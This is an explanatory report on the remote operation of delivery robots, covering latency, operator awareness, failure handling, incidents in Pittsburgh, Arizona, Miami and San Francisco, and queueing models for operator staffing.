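Returning control can go wrong too, if the operator thinks the robot is driving itself while it is still following the operator's last command. The Haifa researchers therefore want the screen to show clearly whether the robot or the operator is in control. The car study's experts did not settle whether the operator should have to ask for control or the vehicle should switch to remote operation by itself and wait for commands.

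### Where half a second goes

Remote driving involves two technical delays. The first, which engineers call glass-to-glass latency, is the time between an event happening in front of the camera and appearing on the operator's screen. The second is the time between the operator moving the controls and the vehicle moving.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the video and steering delays on a research car in a Luxembourg car park. To time the steering, they fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. To time the video, they set a lamp in front of the car's camera to light up when the car's steering wheel moved, and a light sensor on the operator's monitor detected it. The video delay averaged 193 milliseconds and the steering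 delay 306, about half a second in total.

The commercial 4G and 5G networks added only 10 to 15 milliseconds in each direction. The rest of the delay came from the camera, video processing, monitor, control software and steering mechanism. In that car park, a faster camera and steering motor could have reduced the delay more than a better network. But the car had to stand still during the tests because of the measuring cables, so the results don't show what happens when a vehicle passes from one mast to the next.

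Other experiments found similar video delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 milliseconds, and *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds, plus 18 to 20 for the 5G network. The head of Ottopia, which sells remote-operation software, told VentureBeat in 2020 that customers needed less than 100 milliseconds. Commercial systems may be faster than these research prototypes, but their makers would have to publish measurements to show it.

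Distance adds to the delay. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal from Los Angeles to Helsinki, some 9,000 km away, needs at least 45 milliseconds. *5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (2026) finds that the delay is also less predictable when the data travels over the internet than when the control centre is inside the mobile carrier's own network. A remote operator can partly compensate for a constant delay by steering early, but that doesn't work if the delay keeps changing.

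The next table shows how far a robot moves during each kind of delay, at walking pace, at the top speed of Serve's third-generation robot and at Coco 2's top speed on the road.

| Delay | At 6 km/h | At 11 mph | At 13 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms (network, one way) | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.09 m |
| 300 ms | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 500 ms (picture and steering) | 0.8 m | 2.5 m | 2.9 m |
| 10 s (understanding the scene) | 17 m | 49 m | 58 m |

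The last row explains why robots normally stop before they hand over. The 500 ms row matters when an operator is already driving and a child steps out. With the delays that Provost and colleagues measured, the operator sees the child after 0.2 seconds, takes perhaps one second to react, and waits another 0.3 seconds for the command to take effect. If the robot brakes at 0.5 g, it comes to rest after 2.8 metres at 6 km/h and 9.8 metres at 11 mph, compared with 0.6 and 3.4 metres for a robot that brakes by itself. (Provost and colleagues timed the steering, and a brake command could be faster or slower.)

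*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* concludes that the measured delay allows safe remote driving below 20 km/h. It bases this on the delay and its possible measurement error, without testing how often people crash. Pavement robots travel well below that speed, but Coco 2 can slightly exceed it on the road.

### Seeing the street for the first time

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for a person's grasp of a scene, and a common model divides it into three levels. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies the model to remote operators. They must first perceive the relevant things, such as a van and a cyclist. They must then understand how these relate, for instance that the van hides the cyclist from a turning driver. Finally, they must predict what will happen next.

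Making sense of an unfamiliar traffic scene takes seconds even on a simple road. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people short clips of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the final scene by placing cars on a plan. The placements improved as the clips got longer, up to 7 to 12 seconds. Estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants were not remote operators, but they had to understand unfamiliar traffic on a monitor, as an operator does. An operator also has to do other things, such as find out why the robot stopped, but a skip blocking a quiet pavement is easier to understand than three lanes of cars.

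An operator can have control of a robot without understanding its situation. A Haifa interviewee said that having gained control of the robot "doesn't mean I understand the situation". Another described switching from one robot to the next with nothing carried over from the first. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, a study for the American standards institute NIST, therefore treats the time to intervene and the time to gain awareness as separate quantities. Research on drivers inside cars can blur this distinction. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), one definition counts takeover time only until the first visible sign that the driver is physically returning to the controls, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding why.

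Coco's handover is reportedly much faster than any of this. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, claims in its profile *Coco Robotics* that control passes to an operator in under 300 milliseconds. Sacra names no source for the figure and doesn't say when the timing starts and stops. Its shorter article, *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, repeats the figure in a commentary on an interview with Coco's founders. But the founders never mention it in the interview transcript, Asplund's *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*.

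If the number is right, it probably describes the time the software takes to switch the controls over, or the video delay. It can't include the time an operator needs to understand a new street, since most people take 200 milliseconds or more just to press a button when a light comes on. An operator already watching that robot would need less time, but Zach Rash, Coco's chief executive, says in the interview that the company's software switches operators between orders and between countries whenever they have spare time. An operator may therefore go from a pavement in Miami to one in Helsinki, where the signs and people's habits at crossings are different. This uses paid time efficiently, but it also means that operators often start with a scene they have never seen.

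### What the camera leaves out

Even with plenty of time, an operator has less information than a person standing next to the robot. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* cites a 2001 experiment in which people who watched a place by video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

One cause is the field of view. A wider lens shows more of the street but spreads the same number of pixels over it. In an image 1,280 pixels across, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres away is 23 pixels wide through an ordinary lens with a 90-degree view, and 13 through a 120-degree lens. Companies can instead mount cameras on all four sides, but the operator then has to combine several pictures.

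A single camera also doesn't measure depth directly, so a small box nearby can look like a large one further off. Distance is even harder to judge when the camera is low. Points 5 and 10 metres ahead are almost 9 degrees apart for an adult whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground, but less than 3 degrees apart for a camera at half a metre, so the pavement ahead fills only a narrow strip of the picture. A map made from lidar data can give the operator these distances.

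The software also has to compress the video. Uncompressed colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 images a second needs about 660 megabits per second, so if the mobile link can carry only 3, the software has to discard more than 99% of the data. It sends mainly the changes between images and drops fine detail, which could include a thin chain or the edge of a glass door. When the connection gets worse, the software has to lower the resolution further or let the video lag. DriveU, another supplier of remote-operation technology, told VentureBeat that it adjusts the resolution continuously and combines several modems to get more capacity.

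Sound is often missing too, although some robots carry microphones. Without sound, an operator can't hear a siren or a car approaching from behind. No robot lets the operator feel the jolt of a wheel dropping into a hole. One Haifa interviewee said that driving from a screen takes much more concentration because hearing and bodily sensations are gone.

These limits may partly explain the mistakes people made when driving cars remotely with a safety driver on board. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), remote drivers often braked too late for stop signs or too hard when something unexpected happened. Safety drivers had to step in significantly more often for those with less than 200 km of remote driving experience. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) likewise names delay and poor video quality as reasons remote drivers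 lose track of a scene.

Giving a remote operator more video does not always help. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) tested what people understood from driving videos with and without a rear view. They did worse with the rear view. In another experiment, people responded faster and more accurately when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen. A delivery robot that has to reverse needs a rear camera, but it may be better to show the operator its picture only when the robot is reversing.

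### Fifteen interviews

The Haifa researchers knew of no earlier study devoted to the remote operation of delivery robots. They interviewed 15 industry people in five countries, many of them at young companies, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Two researchers coded some transcripts independently, comparing their results twice, then divided up the remaining transcripts. Towards the end they found no substantially new themes, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would have added little.

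Seven of the 15 interviewees named the connection as a main obstacle. Tall buildings weaken the signal, and the robots themselves can overload the network. One interviewee imagined many robots stopping at the same puddle and all their operators opening several cameras at once, so that the connection would be worst when the most robots needed it.

Some people caused problems by pushing robots over or putting a bucket over the cameras, and others by crowding round out of curiosity. An operator cannot solve these problems by steering, but can use the loudspeaker to ask people to move or to help a fallen robot up. Interviewees also mentioned snow, broken pavements, steep slopes, jammed lids and places where the rules require a person to take the robot across the road.

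One interviewee said a good driver could work for 12 hours with a good interface, but would be exhausted after four with badly placed buttons and a slow connection. The same person had seen many operators send for the field team too early because they got frustrated with the troubleshooting script.

The researchers propose a screen that always shows the front camera, the map and the robot's status, with other views that the operator can enlarge or hide. Commands that suit the current situation would appear first, and the operator could play recorded messages to passers-by. A warning, or a less prominent button, would discourage operators from calling the field team too soon. The system could also save an operator's route around a roadblock for the next robot, and choose routes where mobile networks are less crowded. For operators who work far from the robots, the researchers suggest simulations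 and on-screen guidance on local conditions.

These remedies are sensible but untested. The study has no response times, error rates or counts of how often each problem occurs, and few participants worked in a control room. It can therefore show that a problem exists, but not which problem a company should fix first. In a later step of the Haifa project, the team analysed the operators' tasks and designed command menus with participants (Lanir, 2025). An experiment could compare those menus with a joystick and measure how long people take to get a robot moving safely.

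### Proving who sent the command

An operator may be able to open the robot's lid, talk to passers-by and drive the robot into the road. Anyone who can impersonate the operator can do the same. The head of Ottopia lists encryption, along with video compression, among the main technologies of remote operation.

Encryption scrambles the data so that an eavesdropper can't watch the video, which may show faces and customers' front doors. But it doesn't prove who sent a message, and with some methods an attacker can alter an encrypted message without being able to read it. To authenticate a command, the operator's computer calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. The robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the command if the codes don't match.

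An attacker could still record a genuine "go" and send it again an hour later. To prevent this, each message also needs a serial number or a time, which the code has to cover so that nobody can change it. The robot can then reject any command it has already received or that is too old, including a genuine approval delayed by the network.

The operator's computer must also verify the robot's identity. Otherwise, an operator might approve a crossing for one robot after watching video from another.

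These protections don't help if someone logs in with an operator's stolen password. A company can limit the damage by giving each account only the permissions its owner needs, so that an observer can't send commands and an operator can control only the robots assigned to them. These limits matter more when operators don't share a control room, as at one company in the Haifa study, whose operators were spread across the United States. Cryptography also can't stop someone from jamming the radio signal, which would leave the robot without an operator's help.

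## Is stopping and waiting safe?

A robot that loses contact with its operator, whether through jamming or a weak signal, can usually stop and wait, as it does in most other kinds of trouble. At walking pace it needs about a metre to stop. It has no passengers, and on a wide pavement people can walk round it, so it can stand for an hour without doing much harm. A car that stops in a traffic lane is more dangerous, because the next driver may run into it.

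The remote operator works as a fallback only because waiting is usually harmless. In the example of a skip on the pavement, help took 25 seconds, but it could have taken ten minutes without hurting anybody. That isn't true in the middle of a road. If dangerous encounters happen at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one during a wait of W minutes is

1 − e^(−λW)

Suppose that, on average, someone trips over a robot stopped on a pavement once every 10,000 minutes, while a car nearly hits a robot stopped in the road once every ten minutes. A one-minute wait then carries a risk of 0.01% on the pavement and 9.5% in the road. Hiring enough operators to halve the wait would roughly halve both risks, but moving the robot off the road before it waits would cut the risk almost a thousandfold.

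Some delivery robots are heavy and fast. DoorDash's Dot weighs 350 pounds (159 kg) and can reach 20 mph (32 km/h), according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). At that speed it has about 67 times the kinetic energy of Avride's 68 kg robot at walking pace. Dot also uses bike lanes, where a cyclist may have to swerve into traffic to get past it if it stops.

### A brake that needs power to let go

A power-off brake engages when it loses power. Springs press a friction disc against a plate, and an electromagnet holds the springs back while the robot is moving. If the battery dies or a cable breaks, the magnet loses its pull and the springs clamp the disc.

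Serve uses a brake of this type made by Miki Pulley, according to Design World's *Miki Pulley Power-Off Brakes in Serve Robotics Autonomous Level 4 Self-Driving Robot*, which gives the supplier's account. The brake draws current only while the robot is moving, so the robot can wait on a slope without using its battery to stay in place. Serve's head of mechanical engineering praises the brake's "static hold", but holding a parked robot is easier than stopping one at 11 mph, so his praise isn't evidence of how well the brake stops a moving robot.

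A frozen computer is harder to deal with than a dead battery, because the current keeps flowing and the brake stays open. Engineers commonly add a watchdog, a small circuit that receives a pulse from the computer every few milliseconds and cuts the current if the pulses stop. A watchdog can't detect bad judgement, because a computer that has mistaken wet cement for pavement still sends its pulses on time.

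But the brake's springs clamp wherever the robot loses power, including halfway across a road. The brake then stays locked until power returns, so people can't easily roll the robot out of the way. Some power-off brakes have a hand lever that releases them, but thieves could use it too, and on a slope the robot might roll off.

Engineers can reduce that last problem by duplicating parts, so that a second battery or motor controller can get the robot to the kerb if the first fails. On its *Meet Dot* page, DoorDash describes Dot's design as redundant and fail-safe but doesn't say which parts it has duplicated.

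### When the link drops

Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, has argued that a company can't rely on remote operation for safety, because it would need a mobile network that never fails and operators who never make mistakes. According to All Global News' *Serve Robotics*, he told TechCrunch that the video may lag or the connection may drop just when somebody has to step in. Serve therefore put the emergency braking on the robot. But its robots also turned on their video at junctions, according to Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*, and losing contact with an operator there is risky. Serve's annual report for 2025 still lists connectivity problems among the possible causes of safety incidents.

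The robot's response to a dropped link should depend on who is driving and where. During remote driving, it has to stop, or at least stop following the last command. To detect the loss, it can expect a message at regular intervals and start a timer when one fails to arrive. With a half-second timer, a robot at 13 mph travels almost 3 metres before it starts to brake. A shorter timer would reduce this distance but stop the robot at every brief network interruption.

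A robot driving itself along a pavement can carry on to a good waiting place. If it stops where a tall building blocks the signal, it may wait forever, so it should turn back to where it last had a signal.

A robot that loses its connection to the operator halfway across a road should normally keep going. With 3.5 metres left, it reaches the kerb in about two seconds. If it stops, it stays in the traffic until the connection returns. Continuing works only if the robot can check for cars by itself. A robot that needs an operator to watch for cars has no good option if the connection drops while it is crossing, so it shouldn't set off on a weak connection.

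With other faults too, the robot should move when moving is less risky than waiting. If one of its cameras fails in the road, driving the last three metres without it might carry a 1% chance of hitting somebody. That is a high risk, but waiting there for a minute carries a 9.5% risk, so the robot should keep going. On the pavement, where a minute's wait carries a 0.01% risk, it should stay put.

A robot that has lost its link can't call for help. The company's software has to detect that the robot has stopped transmitting and send someone to its last known position.

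### A kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot stood on the kerb ramp at the far side. In the opening of her essay, reprinted by NCDJ (2019), a centre for journalism on disability, she wrote that the robot hadn't crossed with the other pedestrians and didn't move as the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She got onto the pavement by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which could have left her stuck halfway.

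The robot was waiting to cross and had not broken down. Starship spokesman Henry Harris-Burland said robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that junction, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The university had paused the tests within two hours of Ackerman's complaint on Twitter, and Harris-Burland apologised the next morning. On the evening of 22 October, after looking at the robot's video, Starship sent a new statement without the apology. Harris-Burland said the video showed Ackerman going past the robot "without stopping" (The Pitt News, 2019).

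Both sides agree that Ackerman reached the pavement, but they disagree on whether she first had to stop in the road. Even by Starship's account, its robot was standing where it was designed not to. Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month, according to The Spoon's *Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*. Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks* (2019) describes a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three traffic light cycles.

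Starship changed its maps to leave extra space at crossings and resumed testing under human supervision, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*. Ackerman had doubted that a robot could wait anywhere without causing the problem. She may be right about narrow pavements, where a robot waiting behind the ramp may block the pavement instead.

An emergency brake or a detector of unfamiliar scenes would not have helped, because the robot was at the waiting point marked on its map. Nothing in the situation would have triggered a call to an operator. Even if the robot had called one, the light would probably have changed before the operator could open the video and understand the scene.

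### A police operation in Arizona

In 2026 a Dot on its way to a customer in Chandler, Arizona, drove up to a house where police were dealing with a possible weapons incident. Officers told it to turn around, but it kept moving towards the restricted area, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*. Police set off a stun grenade at the house, and a DoorDash technician eventually took the robot away in a truck. The police trade outlet Officer produced the article with generative AI tools from a local television report.

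Moritz, a legal writer for FindLaw, reports that DoorDash said its robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the police managed the scene. Both accounts can be true if the robot first drove on and then stopped. In its statement, DoorDash doesn't say whether the robot's own software or a remote operator made it stop.

Once the robot was inside the police perimeter, standing still may well have been the best choice, because armed officers don't want a 159 kg machine moving around behind them. But DoorDash's description starts after the point where the robot should have turned back. Software that treats a person in its path as an obstacle won't necessarily respond to a police officer's order. Avride's system, which looks for police tape and alerts an assistant, is meant for this kind of scene.

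The police could also close the street to robots. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, for the company's driverless taxis, gives emergency services a number to call to keep the cars out of an area. The caller has to give the coordinates, the reason and a badge number, among other details. This is practical for a burst water main, but officers outside a house with a gunman in it may be too busy to call, so a dispatcher would have to do it for them.

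### Fifteen minutes on the tracks

At about 8 p.m. on 15 January 2026, a passenger train destroyed a Coco robot that was standing on a railway crossing in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been there for roughly 15 minutes (Fox Business, *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot*, 2026). He also said an Uber Eats courier had called the company to report its location, and that the train came within minutes of the call (FOX 7 Austin, *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami*, 2026). Both outlets rely on Dapelo for the timing.

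Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" during the crossing. It said the robot wasn't making a delivery, human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time, and its robots had been crossing the same tracks several times a day. If the fault was in the motors or wheels, a pilot could have seen the robot but not moved it. Phoning the railway would have been more useful, since American crossings have a sign with an emergency number for this purpose. Coco didn't say in its statement to Fox Business whether anyone called.

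A train driver can do little to avoid hitting a knee-high robot in the dark, because a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 metres to stop. If trains pass every 30 minutes and can't stop in time, a robot that breaks down on the track at a random moment and stays there for 15 minutes has a 50% chance of being hit.

A rare failure can also become fairly regular in a large fleet. Suppose a fault immobilises a robot once in 2,000 km, and each robot crosses 5 metres of track four times a day. One robot then covers about 7 km of track a year and 100 robots cover 730 km, so a robot would get stranded on the tracks about once every three years. These numbers are invented, but they show why the thousands of miles without a major incident that Coco cites in Miami are weak evidence about the risk at a railway crossing.

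No one was reported hurt. Patronis (2026), a Florida congressman, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, to ask whether it was investigating the collision and what it recommended to prevent others. He said in a press release that the incident exposed a gap in understanding of how autonomous vehicles interact with railways, according to Lassen (2026), in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*.

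### What disabled people ask of a stalled robot

After the Pittsburgh incident, researchers began to consult the people a stationary robot is most likely to block. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities by video call, showing them pictures and videos of robots. They then interviewed eight roboticists and held four workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist.

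All 15 participants worried about the lack of space on pavements, and 14 reacted badly to a picture of several robots together. Some said that to get past a robot they would have to leave the pavement, perhaps without being able to get back up, or cross grass, where a wheelchair can sink in after rain. Three said a robot that stops to let them pass may stop right in their path. The wheelchair user then has to steer around it, which takes effort and careful manoeuvring in a manual wheelchair, even if the stop looks polite to the engineer.

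The interviewees wanted to be able to send the robot off the pavement with a button or a voice command. Two asked for a direct line to the operator in case the robot broke down. They recognised that an operator might not be free, and wanted the robot to tell passers-by how to disable it temporarily and move it out of the way.

Voice commands and buttons both have drawbacks. Three people preferred voice commands because they wouldn't have to stop what they were doing, but another feared that the software wouldn't understand accents. Buttons are simple, but some people can't reach them on a small robot. Heather Tomko, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, told The Pitt News that she couldn't reach Starship's two-foot-tall robots.

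Most of this comes from people imagining an encounter, so the study can't show which control would work best on a street. In interviews, roboticists told Han and colleagues that companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong, as Starship did when it redrew its maps.

A robot that stands still can also be a problem for people who can't see it. Girma (2020), a deafblind disability-rights advocate, met a delivery robot while out with her guide dog. She hoped the robot would detect her and roll away, but it stayed where it was, and the dog sat down.

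### Getting the robot out of the way

None of the obvious remedies would have solved all three cases.

| Remedy | Kerb ramp, Pittsburgh | Police operation, Arizona | Railway, Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a crossing only if the exit is clear | No, the robot had not set off | No | No, it broke down on the way |
| Continue to a safer spot | Yes | Yes, before it reached the police | Only if the wheels still turned |
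| Control for bystanders | Yes, if within reach | Yes, for the police | Dangerous to use |
| Field crew | Too slow | Removed the robot | Too slow |
| Different route or waiting place | Yes | Yes, if told of the closure | Yes |

The rule about a clear exit does prevent other bad stops. Before it sets off, the robot checks that it has room on the far side and can get there before the signal changes. At 6 km/h it needs 12 seconds to cross a 20-metre road, plus a margin. In a Detroit pilot, robots struggled with a wide road that had a short walk signal and a median they couldn't use, according to Streetsblog California's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022). A robot with this rule would never start crossing such a road, so the company would have to take the crossing off its map. Engineers should also forbid the robot to wait in a place that somebody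 else needs as an exit.

A robot can continue to a safer spot only if it still works and there is a spot to go to. Serve Robotics says that its robots recognise wheelchairs and will yield or pull off the pavement so that the person doesn't have to move. Between a wall and a row of parked cars, there may be nowhere to pull off. New York Review of Architecture's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* quotes a company representative who said that operators are trained to take over in that case. He also said "we'll sit there forever" if other pedestrians don't make way.

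Bystander controls need limits, because not every bystander means well. A button that made the robot reverse at once could send it into the road or a child. A safer button would trigger a check of the surrounding space, with the software moving the robot only if the space is clear, and would also alert an operator. For a robot that has broken down, a brake release that works only while somebody holds it would let people push the robot aside without letting it roll away.

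Serve prints a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, and has staff on call during operating hours. The number would help someone who finds a robot blocking a doorway, but not someone in Ackerman's position, who had only seconds to act. In Miami, a phone call to the company didn't save the robot.

People also free stuck robots without being asked, and some researchers want robots to encourage this. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) had 24 people meet a robot in virtual reality that was blocked, stuck or unable to press the button at a crossing. The robot asked for help in speech, showed emotion or projected a small game onto the ground, such as one where people pushed the robot forward to chase ghosts. The games made people more willing to help, especially when the job took more effort. Encouraging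 help is fine on a pavement, but on a railway or a busy road the robot should tell people to keep away. Someone pushing it there could be run over, which is much worse than losing the robot.

Field crews have to deal with the remaining cases. Streetsblog California reports that some robots in San Jose got stuck or tipped over on obstacles and stopped working altogether. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* describes a robot in a 2023 study that needed a person to free it from a grate. But crews are slow to arrive. A van averaging 20 km/h can reach a robot within five minutes only if it starts less than 1.7 km away. One crew can then cover about 9 square kilometres, so a city of 100 square kilometres would need at least 12 crews on duty, and more if a storm stopped many robots at once.

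The remaining option for railways is to choose routes that avoid the tracks, because a robot that never crosses them can't break down on them, whatever fails. The company then has to serve customers on the other side from restaurants there, send the robots over a bridge, or lose those customers. Coco's robots were crossing the Miami tracks several times a day, and at least the last trip carried no food.

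## How many robots can one operator look after?

A robot that has stopped in a safe place may still wait a long time if its operator is busy with another one. When each operator looks after more robots, help costs less per delivery, but the robots wait longer for it. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it with a short formula:

FO = NT/IT + 1

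Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can manage alone before it needs help. Interaction time (IT) is how long one intervention takes. If a robot drives for 20 minutes between calls and each call takes one minute, the operator can help 20 other robots while the first one drives, so the fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21 robots.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. IT has to include the time the operator needs to understand the scene. Help with the skip on the pavement took 25 seconds, including ten for this, which gives a fan-out of 49 if NT is 20 minutes. Leaving out those ten seconds would raise it to 81. False alarms interrupt the operator too. If each robot also raises one every five minutes, and the operator takes ten seconds to dismiss it, the fan-out in the first example drops from 21 to 13.

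### Twenty-one robots and one operator

Even with the right inputs, 21 robots is too many. The formula assumes that each robot calls just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real calls come at irregular times, so three robots may call within a minute and then none for five minutes. The operator can't work ahead during the quiet minutes, so robots have to wait when calls overlap.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the length of the wait. In the table, the two times still average 20 minutes and one minute but vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).

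| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% of the time | 13 s |
| 10 | 46% | 39 s |
| 15 | 67% | 83 s |
| 21 | 87% | 3 min 11 s |

With 21 robots, the average wait for help is three times as long as the help itself. The operator still has nothing to do for 13% of the shift, because sometimes none of the robots needs help. A three-minute wait may be harmless on a wide pavement, but a robot waiting on a kerb ramp would block it for several changes of the traffic light.

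### Sharing twelve operators

A company can shorten the wait by putting all calls into one queue for the next free operator. Suppose 12 operators look after 210 robots and each call takes one minute. If each robot still calls about once every 21 minutes, the operators receive about 10 calls a minute.

The fan-out formula would give this fleet 10 operators. They would receive ten minutes of work every minute and never have a moment to catch up after a busy spell. To work out how much 12 operators improve on this, engineers use the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges. The chance that a call has to wait is

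P = T/(S + T)

where

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here c is the number of operators and a is the workload, which is calls per minute times minutes per call. With c = 12 and a = 10, S is about 15,348 and T about 12,526, so P, the share of calls that wait, is 45%. The average wait over all calls is P/(c − a) times the length of a call, or about 13 seconds.

| Operators | Calls that wait | Average wait | Calls that wait over a minute |
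|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 68% | 41 s | 25% |
| 12 | 45% | 13 s | 6% |
| 13 | 29% | 6 s | 1.4% |
| 15 | 10% | 1 s | under 0.1% |

Twelve operators for 210 robots is 17.5 robots each. An operator working alone with only 15 robots kept them waiting 83 seconds on average, so sharing the calls helps a great deal. But operators who take any call often get a street they have never seen. If this lengthened the average call from 60 to 75 seconds, 12.5 minutes of work would come in every minute, more than 12 operators could handle.

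The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that any operator can take any call, and that robots wait in order of arrival without giving up. It ignores the fact that a robot already in the queue can't make another call, but this matters little here while the queue is short. The independence assumption is the most worrying, because one storm can stop many robots at once.

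If the storm doubles the calls to 20 a minute, the operators finish 12 and the backlog grows by 8 every minute. After ten minutes, 80 robots are waiting, and the next one to call will wait almost seven minutes. When the storm passes and calls fall back to 10 a minute, the operators have capacity for only two extra calls a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear the queue. (In a fleet of 210, the backlog would grow more slowly as more of the robots came to a standstill, which isn't much comfort.)

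### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

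*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is Waymo's own account of the outage. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally sends a request for a "confirmation check" before it goes. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog, and late replies sometimes added to the congestion.

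Asking for confirmation is sensible when one traffic light fails, because few cars meet it. But during the power cut, cars all over the city had reason to ask on the same day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes and one in ten asks for a check. That makes 10 extra calls a minute, enough to overwhelm the 12 operators in the earlier example. The figure of 7,000 counts successful crossings, so it doesn't show how many cars had to wait for an answer, or for how long.

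Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, operators may have to move particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If operators take calls in order of arrival, one might spend a minute on a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still tenth in the queue.

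Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also began a software update to give the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts. Reducing the number of calls makes more sense than hiring for the worst day, because the imaginary control room would need at least 21 operators to keep up with 20 calls a minute, and half of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

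A delivery company has some advantages in a power cut. Its robots can wait on the pavement instead of in a traffic lane, and it can stop taking orders until the queue shrinks. An operator could also answer one question for all the robots in the district, for example by telling them to avoid dark crossings. Giving them all permission to cross would be riskier, because one wrong answer would reach the whole fleet.

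### What the companies disclose

To calculate its fan-out, a company needs to know how often its robots call for help and how long each call takes, but outsiders rarely get either number.

Starship comes closest to publishing how often its operators step in. Going by the figures that Chris Smith gave Pulse 2.0, they do so at about 1,250 road crossings a day, or 1% of the total. Smith also said the robots make about two crossings a second, which is consistent with the daily total if nearly all crossings happen within about 17 hours. Operators would then step in about 1.2 times a minute during those hours. If each intervention took one minute, three operators could handle them with an average wait of 5 seconds, according to the Erlang C formula.

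Three people for a fleet of over 3,000 robots would be a fan-out of over 1,000, which is hard to believe. The calculation covers only crossings, so it leaves out robots that call for help from an unfamiliar driveway or a blocked pavement. It also leaves out time operators spend watching a crossing without stepping in. Smith doesn't define "intervention", so it's unclear whether a robot that waited for an operator's approval counts as having needed help.

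In the same interview, he says Starship's robots make about 100 deliveries a week for the chemical company Wacker with "more than 95% full autonomy". If that is a share of deliveries, up to five a week need help. If it is a share of distance or time, many more deliveries could need help. Smith also describes a control panel for a thousand robots, on which he and Heinla picked out single robots to watch, but this doesn't show that one person could look after all thousand.

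Serve said in older company filings, which Kim and colleagues reproduce in the appendix to CostNav, that one remote supervisor could safely monitor up to four moving robots. It estimated that the robots could navigate over 80% of their operating environment autonomously. As of January 2024, fewer than 1 in 500 deliveries needed physical help from an employee.

Serve Robotics (2026) gives neither a ratio of robots to operators nor an intervention rate in its results for 2025, published in March. It reports a delivery completion rate of 99.8%, and Kashani later gave 99.9%, but neither figure shows how often operators helped. The older 80% figure is a share of the environment, so if the other 20% includes the junctions, a robot may need help on every trip.

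| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, 99% | Road crossings without intervention | Help away from crossings, and time spent watching |
| Starship, over 95% at Wacker | "Full autonomy", undefined | Whether it refers to deliveries, distance or time |
| Serve, 99.8% | Completed deliveries | All remote help |
| Serve, over 80% (older filing) | Share of the operating environment | How often a trip passes through the rest |
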